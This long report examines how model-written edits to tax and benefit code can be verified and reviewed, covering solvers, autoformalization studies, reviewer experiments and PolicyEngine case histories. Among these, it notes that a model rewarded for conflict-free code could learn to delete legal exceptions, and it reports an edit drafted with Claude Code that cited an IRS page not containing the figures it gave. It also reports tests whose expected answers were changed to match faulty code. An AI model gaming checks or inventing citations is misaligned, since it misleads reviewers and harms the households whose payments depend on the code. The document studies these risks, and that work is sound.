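Most amendments change the rules for some households and leave everyone else as they were. This gives a specification that doesn't mention any amounts: for every household outside the amendment's scope, the new code must return what the old code returned. A solver checks it by looking for an exception:

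```
find a household and month where
    not in_scope
    and new_benefit != old_benefit
```

For the invented benefit, the scope is everyone from October 2026 except current recipients who haven't had a review:

```
protected = on_benefit_30_september and not reviewed_since
in_scope  = month >= 2026-10 and not protected
```

Given the faulty edit, which only lowers the limit, the solver returns a counterexample such as this one:

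```
month: 2026-10
income: 1900
on_benefit_30_september: yes
reviewed_since: no
old_benefit: 180
new_benefit: 0
```

The solver could also return an income of $2,000 or $1,800.01, since any income above $1,800 and up to $2,000 gives a counterexample. Nobody had to think of testing this household, but whoever wrote the scope had to remember the saving provision. If they had written only `month >= 2026-10`, every household from October onwards would be in scope, the solver would find no counterexample, and the faulty edit would pass.

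The scope also determines which other mistakes the check can catch. The table shows what happens to several edits under three versions of it.

| Edit | Scope: everyone from October | Scope: everyone from October except unreviewed recipients | Same, but only with incomes above $1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | passes |
| Saving provision missing | passes | fails | fails |
| Limit of $1,080, saving provision included | passes | passes | fails |
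| New limit starts on 10 January 2026 | fails | fails | fails |
| Saving provision never ends | passes | passes | passes |
| No change to the code at all | passes | passes | passes |

Narrowing the scope makes the check stricter. With the narrowest scope, the solver can reject the $1,080 limit because a new applicant with an income of $1,500 would lose $300 a month, even though the amendment doesn't affect people with that income. But a model that changes nothing still passes. For the solver to reject the last two edits, the specification must also require the intended change, in this case that every household in the narrowest scope gets nothing.

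Together, these two statements determine the payment for every household, so the specification is a second encoding of the amendment. It is much shorter than the engine, and a lawyer could read it in a minute or two. But its author can misread the law too. If one model reads the amendment, overlooks the saving provision and then writes both the scope and the edit, the proof will succeed, since it checks only that the two are consistent, and the unreviewed recipients will still lose their benefit.

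The check should cover everything the engine calculates. If the law on school meals hasn't changed, any difference in a household's entitlement to meals before and after the edit is a fault. The solver would therefore catch an otherwise correct edit to an income limit if the meals scheme uses the same limit.

There doesn't seem to be a published trial of this check on amendments to tax or benefit code. The general technique, proving that two versions of a program give the same results, is well established for other software. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman formalized it in 2009 as regression verification.

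### What Ironproof could check

Blain's Ironproof uses the same technique to check programs translated from COBOL into Python. Ironproof normally does the translation itself, using fixed rules. In April 2026, Blain also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, translate 586 COBOL programs, and ran the same check on the translations.

The solver proved 520 of the model's translations equivalent to the original and found counterexamples for 38. It couldn't check the other 28, either because the Python used features Ironproof doesn't handle or because the solver ran out of time. The results depended heavily on where the COBOL came from:

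| Source of the programs | Programs | Wrong or uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the benchmark | 440 | 0% |
| Hand-written by Blain, or from community projects | 52 | 23% |
| NIST's COBOL test suite | 16 | 44% |
| Tests for the GnuCOBOL compiler | 53 | 51% |
| A public collection of business programs | 25 | 80% |

The percentages overstate the model's errors because they include translations that nobody showed to be wrong. Of the 94 programs in the last three rows, 30 were translated wrongly and 24 had translations that could not be checked. But Blain chose the 586 programs because Ironproof had already proved its own translations of them, which favours short, simple programs. More than half of the proven errors were wrong starting values or counters that were off by one. The model is several releases old, so current models may well do better.

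When a model translates a program, a reviewer can check the new code against the old, which gives the right answer for every input. After an amendment, the old code is right only for households the amendment doesn't affect. This is a good reason not to let a model tidy up code and implement an amendment in the same edit. If the model submits the tidying first, a solver can check that it changes no one's payment. The second edit then contains only the lines that carry out the amendment, so the reviewer has less to read.

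Ironproof's proofs also did not guarantee that a translation gave the same results as the original. In August 2026, Blain took 49 programs by other authors for which an earlier version of Ironproof had proved its own Python translation correct, then compiled and ran the original COBOL. In 24 of them, at least one value differed from the Python's, mainly because COBOL drops digits that don't fit in a field. For example, a two-digit field that receives 105 stores 05. The solver had treated all numbers as exact and unlimited, so in its formulas the field held 105 in both programs.

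Another weakness is that Ironproof uses a single reading of the COBOL both to write the Python and to check it. If it misreads an instruction, the same mistake appears in the Python and in what the Python is checked against, so the proof still succeeds. A similar problem arises when one model writes both the scope and the edit.

Many of the proofs also cover very little. The current version has proved 606 translations, but 540 of the programs take no input and always do the same calculation, so running each one once would have been enough to check its translation. Only 14 proofs cover a range of inputs that affect a proved result. Blain, who has a financial interest in the tool, reports all this openly and also tried the tool on 75 public business programs. It could handle none of them completely, and only one of their 712 paragraphs (COBOL's term for blocks of code). The French family benefits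 fund could not yet use the tool on its COBOL.

Solvers are likely to work better on a modern rules engine. Catala code has no loops or global state, and most benefit formulas multiply an income by a fixed rate, which solvers handle easily.

### Where the specification comes from

If people find it hard to write specifications, a model could draft them from the legal text. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) had models turn written policies into logical rules and then check chatbots' answers against those rules. They reported soundness above 99%, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, shows how they measured it. Most of the researchers were at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon now sells the system.

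A model first converts the policy into rules, which experts can correct. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three models separately translate the question and answer into logic. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. The system approves only answers that do.

An and colleagues tested this on 563 questions with answers, after making some of the answers wrong by removing a condition or reversing a yes or no. They ran each question three times, and the system wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions. Soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, was therefore 99.4%. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report that the tested system approved the answer in 169 of the 1,131 decisions where it was correct, or 14.9%.

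The system approved 179 answers, and 10 of those approvals (5.6%) were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a chatbot that can pass doubtful questions to a person, but it is high for an edit that will decide payments for thousands of households. However, the test covered answers about a policy rather than changes to one, and nobody had corrected the rules beforehand.

Correcting the rules clearly improved the results in a smaller trial on an airline's refund policy. The policy states early on that passengers who don't travel get no refund if their flight operated, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model had encoded the general rule and the exception as two flat statements, so the solver reported a contradiction for a passenger denied boarding. After people spent several hours making corrections, the system approved 20 of the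 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 wrong ones, down from 2. People had used about two thirds of the test questions while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

The contradiction came to light because the model had encoded the exception. If it had left the exception out, the rules would have been consistent but wrong. An and colleagues also list numerical tables, cross-references and unstated time limits as hard to encode without human help, and all three are common in amendments to benefit law.

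To look for omissions, two authors can write the specification separately and use a solver to compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses such comparisons to find ambiguous requirements. If versions of the same sentence repeatedly conflict, the sentence probably has more than one reasonable reading. For the invented benefit, suppose one author puts everyone from October in scope and the other leaves out unreviewed recipients. The solver returns an unreviewed recipient as the case where the specifications differ. A lawyer can then answer a question about that one household without reading either specification.

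In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a provision into logic, back into English and into logic again. They tried this on the Texas transportation code and the Texas parks and wildlife code. A match between the two logical versions is some evidence that the first translation was faithful. It is weaker evidence that nothing was omitted, because if the model drops a saving provision in the first step, the English version will lack it too, and the two logical versions will match without it.

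A reviewer could start from a precise description of what the edit changes, instead of writing a scope in advance. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) applies this approach to the rules that control who may use files and services in a cloud system. The paper found that language models explain such rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Its tool works out exactly which requests a set of rules allows, then uses a model only to simplify the description. With the tool, people reviewing a change got 93% right on the hardest part of the task, up from 39%.

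The equivalent sentence for the faulty edit could be "From October 2026, every household with an income above $1,800 and up to $2,000 loses its benefit, including those already receiving it." A reviewer who has just read the saving provision would probably question the last few words.

### Verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose also using such checks to train models. In mathematics, a model can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones a proof checker accepts. Legal work has lacked an automatic checker of this kind, and they want formal encodings of the law to provide one.

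In this design, a model translates statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala that can also express obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A small program called the verification kernel then checks the result for operations applied to the wrong kind of object, cases without an answer and conflicts between rules. The model uses any errors to try again, and training rewards it for code that passes.

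Catala and its compiler already work, CUTECat can search for gaps and conflicts, and models can write grammatically valid Catala most of the time. The extended language, the kernel and the training are still proposals. Heydari and Leowald cite the French family benefits bug as a success for Catala. They place it in the benefits agency's production software, but Merigoux and colleagues found it in the OpenFisca code behind the simulator.

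The bigger problem is that the reward wouldn't measure whether the code matches the statute. Heydari and Leowald write that the kernel verifies the model's translation of the law, but the checks they describe examine only the code. The faulty edit to the invented benefit would earn the full reward, because it covers every household and contains no conflicting rules.

Training could make this worse. Exceptions cause conflicts, so a model can avoid conflicts by writing fewer exceptions. In the tax example with the low rate for poor households and another for large families, deleting the rule for large families removes the error. A model rewarded for code without conflicts could learn to do this. To prevent it, the reward would need to include cases with known answers, or specifications that someone else wrote from the law. Training requires many of these, and they are expensive to produce.

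### Dates, rounding and discretion

Solvers handle adding days to a date well, because a program can store the date as a number of days and use simple addition. Adding a month is harder, because months differ in length and the law may not define which date is one month after 31 January. CUTECat only runs such calculations on particular dates, so it may miss a case.

If a result depends on only one or two dates, a computer can try every possible value. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, or about 13 million pairs of days. Once compiled, Merigoux and colleagues' family benefits program took half a millisecond per household, so testing every pair at that speed would take around two hours. If all other inputs are fixed, this exhaustive test is as good as a proof.

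The specification still has to define the period correctly, and the definition may be outside the statute. For example, section 121, the US rule on home sales, doesn't define its "2 years" in days, but a Treasury regulation that Merigoux and colleagues cite counts each year as 365 days. A model that reads only the statute could choose 731 days and prove that its code implements that choice, and the code would then refuse the exclusion to someone who qualifies with 730.

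Rounding causes errors that few tests catch. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForTress*, translated scientific programs from Fortran into Python. One Fortran function rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The obvious Python replacement rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. Both round 1.5 to 2, and they agree on every number that isn't halfway between two whole numbers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 50 short pieces of code with this kind of rounding, and it got an average of 34.5 wrong.

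The same thing could happen in the invented benefit if the law rounded payments to the nearest dollar, with halves rounded up. A household with an income of $1,695 is due $241.50, which the law's method and Python's both round to $242. A household with an income of $1,685 is due $244.50, which Python's method rounds to $244 instead of $245. A solver finds the second household immediately if its formulas include the rounding. Goutagny and colleagues modelled Catala's rounding exactly, and their test cases showed that the compiler's Python code sometimes rounded differently from Catala. The 2021 proof did not cover that part of the compiler, and the researchers have since fixed it.

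Dai and colleagues used Lean, another proof assistant, to check the rules their system applies when translating. They got proofs for 121 of 188 entries, 31 of them only after a counterexample exposed a fault and the system repaired it. A model wrote the rules, the proofs and the statements to be proved. Human experts checked the statements, because Lean can check a proof but not whether the statement it proves describes what Fortran really does. An agency would need the same division of work, with lawyers reading the specification and leaving the proof to the software.

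Heydari and Leowald accept that no solver can decide whether a claimant had "good cause" or suffers "hardship". Their design is meant to prove the result for calculations and deadlines. Where the law requires judgment, the design would check only that an argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the last, so people could still dispute the premises.

If the engine takes an official's decision as an input, as the encoding of the British Nationality Act did for judgments of good character, a solver can check whether that decision can change the result. Suppose an official may waive the invented benefit's income limit in cases of hardship. The solver searches for two households that receive different payments even though their inputs differ only in whether the official granted a waiver. If it proves that no such pair exists, granting a waiver never changes a payment,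 so the code has in effect removed the official's power to waive the limit.

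## Studies of the people who review legal code

Tests and proofs still depend on people to work out expected answers, read specifications and decide whether to accept an edit. No published study seems to measure how often people catch a wrong edit that a model proposes to a live tax or benefit engine. The nearest evidence comes from studies of students building legal software, coders separately encoding the same statute, and programmers reviewing ordinary code.

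### Teams that tested their own legal software

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an extract from US bankruptcy law and up to five hours to turn it into an online advice tool. Five teams were single computer scientists, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The sessions took place in 2021, before chatbots could do this kind of work.

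The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel: debts from fraud, child support and alimony, and certain education debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". A correct tool has to consider each debt separately. Only two of the 15 tools did, one from a mixed team and one from a pair of computer scientists. Six mixed teams are too few to show whether having a law student helps, unless the benefit is very large.

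Some of the faulty tools implied that people could escape debts from fraud by enrolling in school. Others stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans never learned that bankruptcy might cancel those loans. Every team tested its tool, but none recognized these errors. Testing with a user who had two kinds of debt would have exposed most of them.

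The law students did little of the testing, and in half of the mixed teams they did none. When one tool failed a test, the programmer ran it again with slightly different inputs and said it worked, and the law student accepted this. In another team, the law student noticed the tool jumping to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the written outline they were working from. The law student couldn't express the correction in terms of the outline, so the team didn't change the tool. An agency could have the same trouble if its lawyers can see that a result is wrong but can't say which part of the code to change.

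Several law students also made a legal test stricter so that a computer could apply it. Courts ask whether a debtor could keep a "minimal" standard of living while repaying a student loan. The students replaced this with the federal poverty line, which is easy to check, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. A reviewer might welcome an edit like this because it looks more precise than the law.

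Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said they would let court clerks use their tool to decide cases, but none of the six law students agreed.

The two successful teams had talked more about the law. In the mixed team, the law student asked how the program worked and then wrote code-like instructions, while the programmer asked about the court cases. In the pair of computer scientists, one partner looked up the statute and talked the other out of a wrong reading. Two teams are too few to show that these discussions made the difference. The participants were inexperienced and had only an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large commercial projects. An agency's staff would know their program much better but would have to find mistakes in a far larger one.

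### How far independent coders agree

Coders with legal training can write very different code for the same provision. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Each defined basic terms, such as "this is a literary work", and combined them into if-then rules. In the first week, they had no contact with one another. In the second, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then encoded other sections separately.

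*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeated the exercise with eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. The researchers trained them in a fixed method, monitored them while they encoded some sections and then left them to do the rest alone. The table shows the percentage of terms and rules that matched.

| Coders and conditions | Terms | Rules | Rules, ignoring differences in wording |
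|---|---|---|---|
| Three research assistants, no contact | 4.3 | 0 | 16.9 |
| The same three, after agreeing on key terms | 57.6 | 1.0 | 38.7 |
| Two groups of students, monitored | 88.9 | 86.7 | 97.3 |
| The same two groups, working alone | 46.8 | 18.1 | 37.5 |

Witt and colleagues report in their introduction that agreement on rules rose from 4% to 58%, but their results table gives those figures for agreement on terms. Agreement on rules was much lower.

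These scores make the disagreement look worse than it was, because they compare the text of the encodings rather than their results. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two rules, and both would be right. Neither study ran the encodings on the same cases to see how often their results differed.

Some of the differences could matter if the law changes. The Act allows fair use for "research or study". One research assistant treated the phrase as a single term, while another separated research from study, as an Australian court had done. The two versions may give most users the same answer, but if Parliament changed the rule for research alone, someone would first have to split the single term wherever the code used it.

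In Dhaka, the share of matching rules fell from 87% to 18% after the monitoring stopped. The later sections may have been harder, but by then the students had also had more practice. The two groups may have agreed under supervision only because both followed the same researchers' guidance. Agreement between two reviewers is similarly weak evidence if one person briefed them both.

Since competent coders write such different code, a reviewer shouldn't reject an edit just because they would have written it differently, and an agency shouldn't use one expert's encoding as an answer key. It makes more sense to agree on the correct results. For the invented benefit, two lawyers could separately work out the payments for a dozen households before seeing the edit. If the lawyers agree but the edit produces different payments, the edit is probably wrong. If the lawyers disagree, perhaps about the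 household that the agency approved on 28 September but first paid on 3 October, the law may have more than one reasonable reading.

The agency then has to choose a reading and record that it made a choice. Witt and colleagues point out that in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they don't give advice before a dispute arises, so an approved answer is always provisional.

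### Lawyers and programmers working in pairs

Catala's developers want lawyers and programmers to settle these readings together while they write the code. In the French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues describe, lawyers instead write a specification in ordinary French, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. Staff at one agency said that the specification often left programmers unsure what to do, and that they spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Tight budgets also limited the number and quality of the lawyers' test cases.

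When a programmer writes code in Catala, a lawyer watches and checks each passage against the law. Liane Huttner, a lawyer on the project, says in Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* that it is hard to teach lawyers Python. The team therefore designed Catala so that lawyers could follow it without training in programming.

Working in pairs makes people read closely. According to Communications of the ACM, Sarah Lawsky and Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers, spent hours debating a fine point in a text that Lawsky teaches every year. The pairs who encoded French housing benefits also found the mistyped €459. But nobody has tested whether a pair makes fewer mistakes than a programmer whose work a lawyer reviews afterwards. Most of the mixed teams in the bankruptcy study divided the work, so we can learn little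 about Catala's method from their results.

If a language model does the programmer's work, the lawyer no longer works with someone who has to ask what a phrase means before encoding it. A model can also produce such questions, but it can instead encode one possible meaning without checking it with the lawyer.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can read Catala code. They showed 18 law students, none of whom had programmed before, the Catala encoding of part of section 121, the US rule on home sales. After a 45-minute introduction to the project and the statute, the students read the code for ten minutes and then questioned its designers for fifteen. The researchers had planted one error by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". At the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of them had spotted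 the error.

The researchers found the results very encouraging after a two-hour session, though they acknowledge that the study lacked scientific rigour. For an agency, the more important result is that five of the seven students were ready to certify faulty code. The students were French and were reading unfamiliar American law, so an agency's own lawyers would probably do better. Because the sample was so small, the plausible detection rate ranges from about 8% to 64%.

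### Reviewing code that a model wrote

People seem to look longer at code when they think a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels marked certain passages as AI-generated and showed the prompt supposedly used for each. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer on labeled passages, but their eye movements suggested that they read them no more thoroughly.

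The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure who found them. In an earlier experiment that Khojah and colleagues cite, people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. In another, reviewers who thought a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. That would be a poor way to review an amendment if the tests leave out one of its clauses.

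Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This is risky for legal edits. Suppose the prompt for the invented benefit was "lower the income limit to $1,800 from 1 October". The faulty edit does exactly that, so a reviewer who compares it with the prompt will approve it. Only someone who has read the amendment can see the mistake.

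Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported two forms of it in a simulated flight task. People missed events when a usually reliable aid failed to alert them, and they followed the aid's wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Reviewers are likely to miss a lost saving provision in the same way they would miss an event without an alert, because nothing prompts them to think about current recipients if the model's explanation doesn't mention them.

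An early mistake can also mislead everyone who works from it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a software change to the wrong problem report. If the person submitting the change accepts the link, later agents summarize the change wrongly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. The paper does not test this risk. An incomplete summary of an amendment could spread through an agency in the same way.

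*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews of the code they were checking. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The model's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. The study used ordinary software, but ten comments about variable names could distract a reviewer of a benefit rule in the same way.

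### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require a person to check a government algorithm, and argues that such requirements often give false assurance. The policies assume that people can recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. If harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame whoever was supposed to be checking.

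Review can give false assurance even when reviewers catch many errors. Suppose that, of 100 faulty edits, an agency's tests catch 80 and its reviewers catch half of the rest, so 10 get through. If the agency then spends less on tests because a person looks at every edit, the tests might catch only 60. The reviewers again catch half of the rest, and 20 get through, the same number as with the original tests and no reviewers.

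The best reply is that reviewing an edit is easier than the tasks in much of Green's evidence. An official given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot check it at the time. Someone reviewing an edit has the statute, can run the code on any household and can usually take a few days. Each error they catch protects everyone the rule covers. Agencies can hardly do away with reviewers anyway, since they also need them for edits that people write.

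This shows only that good review is possible. Most of the teams in the bankruptcy study missed basic errors, even though they had the statute and could run their code. The reply also doesn't address Green's point about blame. Green proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. For edits to a rules engine, the evidence could be the share of known errors that the agency's reviewers catch.

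### Aids to review

Several aids might raise that share, but few people have measured whether they do.

| Aid | Has anyone measured its effect on reviewers? |
|---|---|
| Statute and code side by side | No, only whether law students could follow the code |
| A list of interpretive choices | No |
| Affected cases instead of code | Yes, for rules on access to cloud systems |
| A second model as reviewer | Yes, for ordinary software, with no gain on serious faults |

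Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the Georgetown report on benefit rules, recommends showing people the law, a plain-language version of its logic and the code together. The students who missed the reversed comparison already had the law and the code together, so this layout doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch mistakes. The study had no comparison group without the layout. It should work better for omissions, since a saving provision with no code beneath it is easy to notice, but only if someone has put the provision in the document. Many saving provisions are in a separate schedule or at the end of the amending law.

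From a list of interpretive choices, the reviewer could see that the edit counts income before tax, for example, or treats a household as a recipient from the date of approval. Witt and colleagues' coders did something similar by putting an asterisk beside terms that needed human judgment. In Zhou and colleagues' work on car software, the model that listed the rules also found a password rule whose own example violated it, an error people had overlooked for more than a year. But a model can list only the choices it identifies. If it missed the saving provision, the list would omit it too, and a long, careful list could make the edit look more thorough than it is.

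Reviewers could look at affected households instead of code. This option has the best evidence of the four, though the evidence comes from another field. In an experiment by Vatsa and colleagues, exact descriptions of changes to cloud access rules greatly improved reviewers' answers. Digital Government Hub suggests using models to estimate how a rule change would affect a population, but it did not test whether this helps reviewers find errors.

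Whoever wrote the edit shouldn't choose the households used to check it, because programmers in the bankruptcy study reassured their partners by demonstrating cases that worked. A computer can instead pick some households from each group whose payments change, and some that the amendment was supposed to affect but whose payments stay the same.

A second model can find many bugs by itself. Yang and colleagues asked models to review 1,000 changes to public software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later found and fixed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An earlier version from February 2026 scored 47.7%. For bugs that people had found only after accepting the change, the best score was 64.2%, so a model reviewer can catch mistakes that people miss. The scores don't count false alarms.

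The models did worse on 800 changes from one company's private software, with scores falling by up to 25.5%. More of those bugs could not be recognized from the changed lines alone. The lost saving provision is the same kind of bug, since the added line is correct and the evidence of the error is in the amendment. Reviewing agents, which PolicyEngine already uses, therefore need the amendment, the relevant guidance and the whole program. Some models also trusted misleading descriptions of a change, which is a reason to withhold the editing model's explanation until the reviewing model has finished its own review.

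It may also matter when a person sees the second model's comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that gave them a model's review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study did not report how many faults they found with each tool. A model's comments can redirect a reviewer's attention, so it seems safer for people to write down their own findings before reading them. Nobody appears to have tested this with legal code.

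### Measuring an agency's own reviewers

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the edits they receive. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, shows how to set up such a trial. It used 30 proposed changes to public software, 25 with planted defects and 5 without. For each defect, the researchers defined in advance a test for whether it was still present, and checked that the test detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

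For a benefits engine, the planted errors could be wrong values, wrong dates, lost saving provisions and side effects on other schemes. The agency would tell staff that some edits contain planted errors, without saying which, and make sure that none of those edits could go live. It would also need to include correct edits, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

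Studies should report results by type of error. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 48% to 85%. But they might have caught all ten wrong values and only four of the ten lost saving provisions, a serious weakness that the overall rate would not show.

The same method could test the aids. Half of the reviewers would see the edit only as code, and the other half would also see the affected households. If seeing the households raised the detection rate from 40% to 70%, each half would need to review about 42 faulty edits for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. One agency may not have enough staff time for this, but several agencies could share a set of edits and combine their results.

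## Teams that already let models edit tax and benefit code

PolicyEngine, the nonprofit whose agents write tests and rules separately, works in public, so anyone can read its reviewers' objections to edits that a model drafted. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* describes PolicyEngine's main product as a free web app that estimates taxes and benefits for households in the US and UK and simulates reforms. PolicyEngine doesn't pay benefits, so a mistake in its code produces a wrong estimate but doesn't stop a payment. Its contributors appear under their usernames on GitHub, which hosts its code, and many of their edits are labeled as made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

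### How PolicyEngine divides the work

PolicyEngine (2025) published a set of agents for encoding tax and benefit programs. The first agent gathers official documents. A second writes tests from those documents without access to the code, and a third writes the rules without access to the tests' expected answers. After they finish, a reviewing agent gets access to everything.

The test writer and the rule writer still work from the same documents, so both can make the same mistake if the agent that collects those documents misses a saving provision. Having someone else collect the documents again would guard against this. PolicyEngine advertises "unprecedented accuracy" for the arrangement but gives no error rates with or without separate writers.

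By October 2025, PolicyEngine had 15 agents for this work, including some that check citations or look for unusual cases. One command runs the whole sequence for a new program, such as heating assistance in Idaho. Another reviews a proposed edit and posts its findings without changing anything, and a third applies the fixes and uploads them automatically. The separation is harder to maintain when applying fixes, because a model repairing a failed test usually needs to see what the test expected.

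In its written instructions, PolicyEngine tells its agents to follow the statute when it differs from the usual way of coding a program. For new programs, PolicyEngine asks reviewers to check that there are "no hard-coded values", so a rate or income limit belongs in a parameter file, not a formula. The same rule would exclude a line that returns $180 for one test household. An edit normally stays a draft until the automated checks pass. PolicyEngine says these checks can take more than half an hour when they simulate the whole population.

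### The federal tax figures for 2026

Each autumn, the IRS publishes the next year's tax brackets and deductions. In October 2025, MaxGhenis and others used Claude Code to enter the 2026 figures. This is one of the simplest kinds of annual update, but the draft needed dozens of revisions.

The first version included new limits on contributions to retirement accounts. The next revisions cited page 15 of the IRS document as the source, but the document doesn't contain those limits. The figures had come from projections in the news. The page number could suggest to a reader that someone had checked the document. Later revisions removed first the citation and then the figures. The IRS announced the same amounts in November, so the figures were right and only the citation was false.

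A reviewer, DTrim99, caught a wrong threshold. The draft ended the 24% tax band at $201,775 for both single people and heads of household (mostly unmarried people supporting a child), but for heads of household it ends at $201,750. Since the next rate is 32%, the draft would have set the tax $2 too low for heads of household with incomes above $201,775.

Another reviewer, PavelMakarchuk, questioned how the code rounded figures after adjusting them for inflation. He was wrong about one of the rules, according to the message attached to the resulting revision, but the check found 30 places where the code rounded tax thresholds to the nearest multiple when the statute requires rounding down. The update had added some of these to match how the code already handled the higher brackets. PolicyEngine's instructions warn against this kind of copying.

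Two stored tests show how the error got through. They calculate tax for 2027, and the engine projects that year's thresholds from the 2026 figures.

| Version of the code | Expected tax, first test | Expected tax, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | $291,360 | $147,196 |
| New projections, wrong rounding | $290,683 | $146,350 |
| New projections, correct rounding | $290,689 | $146,355 |

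The contributors changed the expected answers in two tests to match the new code, so both tests passed even though the rounding was wrong. After correcting the rounding, they had to change the answers again.

At one point, the update also applied the inflation-adjustment instruction to the whole child tax credit table, including the age limit of 17. A later revision limited the instruction to the dollar amount.

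### Which year's federal law a state follows

Many states calculate their own tax credits from federal ones. Some follow federal law as it stood on a fixed date, so that later acts of Congress don't automatically change the state's tax. In *Fix federal-state tax conformity for EITC, deductions, and ALDs*, daphnehanse11 (2026) took over a colleague's edit to the code for these rules. Much of the edit was written with Claude Opus 4.7.

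Indiana had just moved its fixed date to 1 January 2026 for tax years from 2026. An early message in the edit's history gave that date correctly and left the change for later. The next revision made the change but used 4 July 2025, the day the One Big Beautiful Bill Act became law. Another revision then added a test that checked for the 4 July date. PavelMakarchuk corrected the date in review, which raised the credit in the test from $432.80 to $442.70. If he had missed the error, the test would have failed when anyone later entered the right date.

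The fixed date should affect the federal credit only if Congress changed the credit's rules between July and January. The federal law in force in July 2025 already contained a formula for raising the credit's dollar limits every year, and applying that formula to a 2026 tax return gives the 2026 limits. The code instead uses the fixed date to look up the limits, so a date in July 2025 changed the credit by returning the 2025 limits.

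The same edit does this to Washington State's credit for low-income workers, with more serious results. Washington follows federal law as of 9 June 2022, and the new code uses the dollar limits from that day. For a worker without children who earns $15,000 in 2026, the calculated credit fell from $342.59 to $223.25, and the contributors changed the test's expected answer to match. They explained that a temporary federal increase had been inflating the old figure, but that increase applied only to 2021. If Washington's law freezes the federal rules but still allows the annual inflation adjustment, the old answer was probably right and the test now expects a wrong one. Someone could check this by comparing the code with the income limits that Washington publishes for the credit each year.

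Other mistakes in the edit were easier to find. The contributors moved the fixed dates into parameter files to avoid hard-coded values. The engine can't store dates there, so it failed to start, and they moved the dates back. A stored test for Hawaii had subtracted a $40,000 pension twice, so they corrected the expected income from $19,166.67 to $59,166.67.

PolicyEngine includes a list of common AI pitfalls in the instructions it gives its models, so a correction in one edit can improve the next. This works for a correction like "Round tax thresholds down," which will remain good advice until Congress changes the rounding rule. But a correction like "Indiana uses 1 January 2026" becomes wrong as soon as Indiana moves its date again, and a model that follows it will then put an old rule into new code. A model also cannot learn from past corrections that a legislature has passed an amendment.

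### Rules that depend on a family's history

Some edits leave out part of the law because the engine can't represent it. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) is a US program of cash aid for poor families with children, and each state sets its own amounts. hua7450 (2025) used Claude Code to encode North Dakota's version in PolicyEngine. To calculate a benefit, the state subtracts a standard deduction for work expenses from a parent's earnings, then ignores 50% of the rest at first. Over a 12-month cycle, that share falls to 35%, then 25%, then zero. PolicyEngine doesn't track how long a family has received TANF, so the code always uses 50%.

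In the edit's example, a parent with two children earns $1,500 a month. The work deduction is 27%, or $405, which leaves $1,095. The state pays $962 minus whatever part of that $1,095 it counts.

| Share of earnings ignored | Income counted | Benefit under the state's rule | Benefit in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $547.50 | $414.50 | $414.50 |
| 35% | $711.75 | $250.25 | $414.50 |
| 25% | $821.25 | $140.75 | $414.50 |
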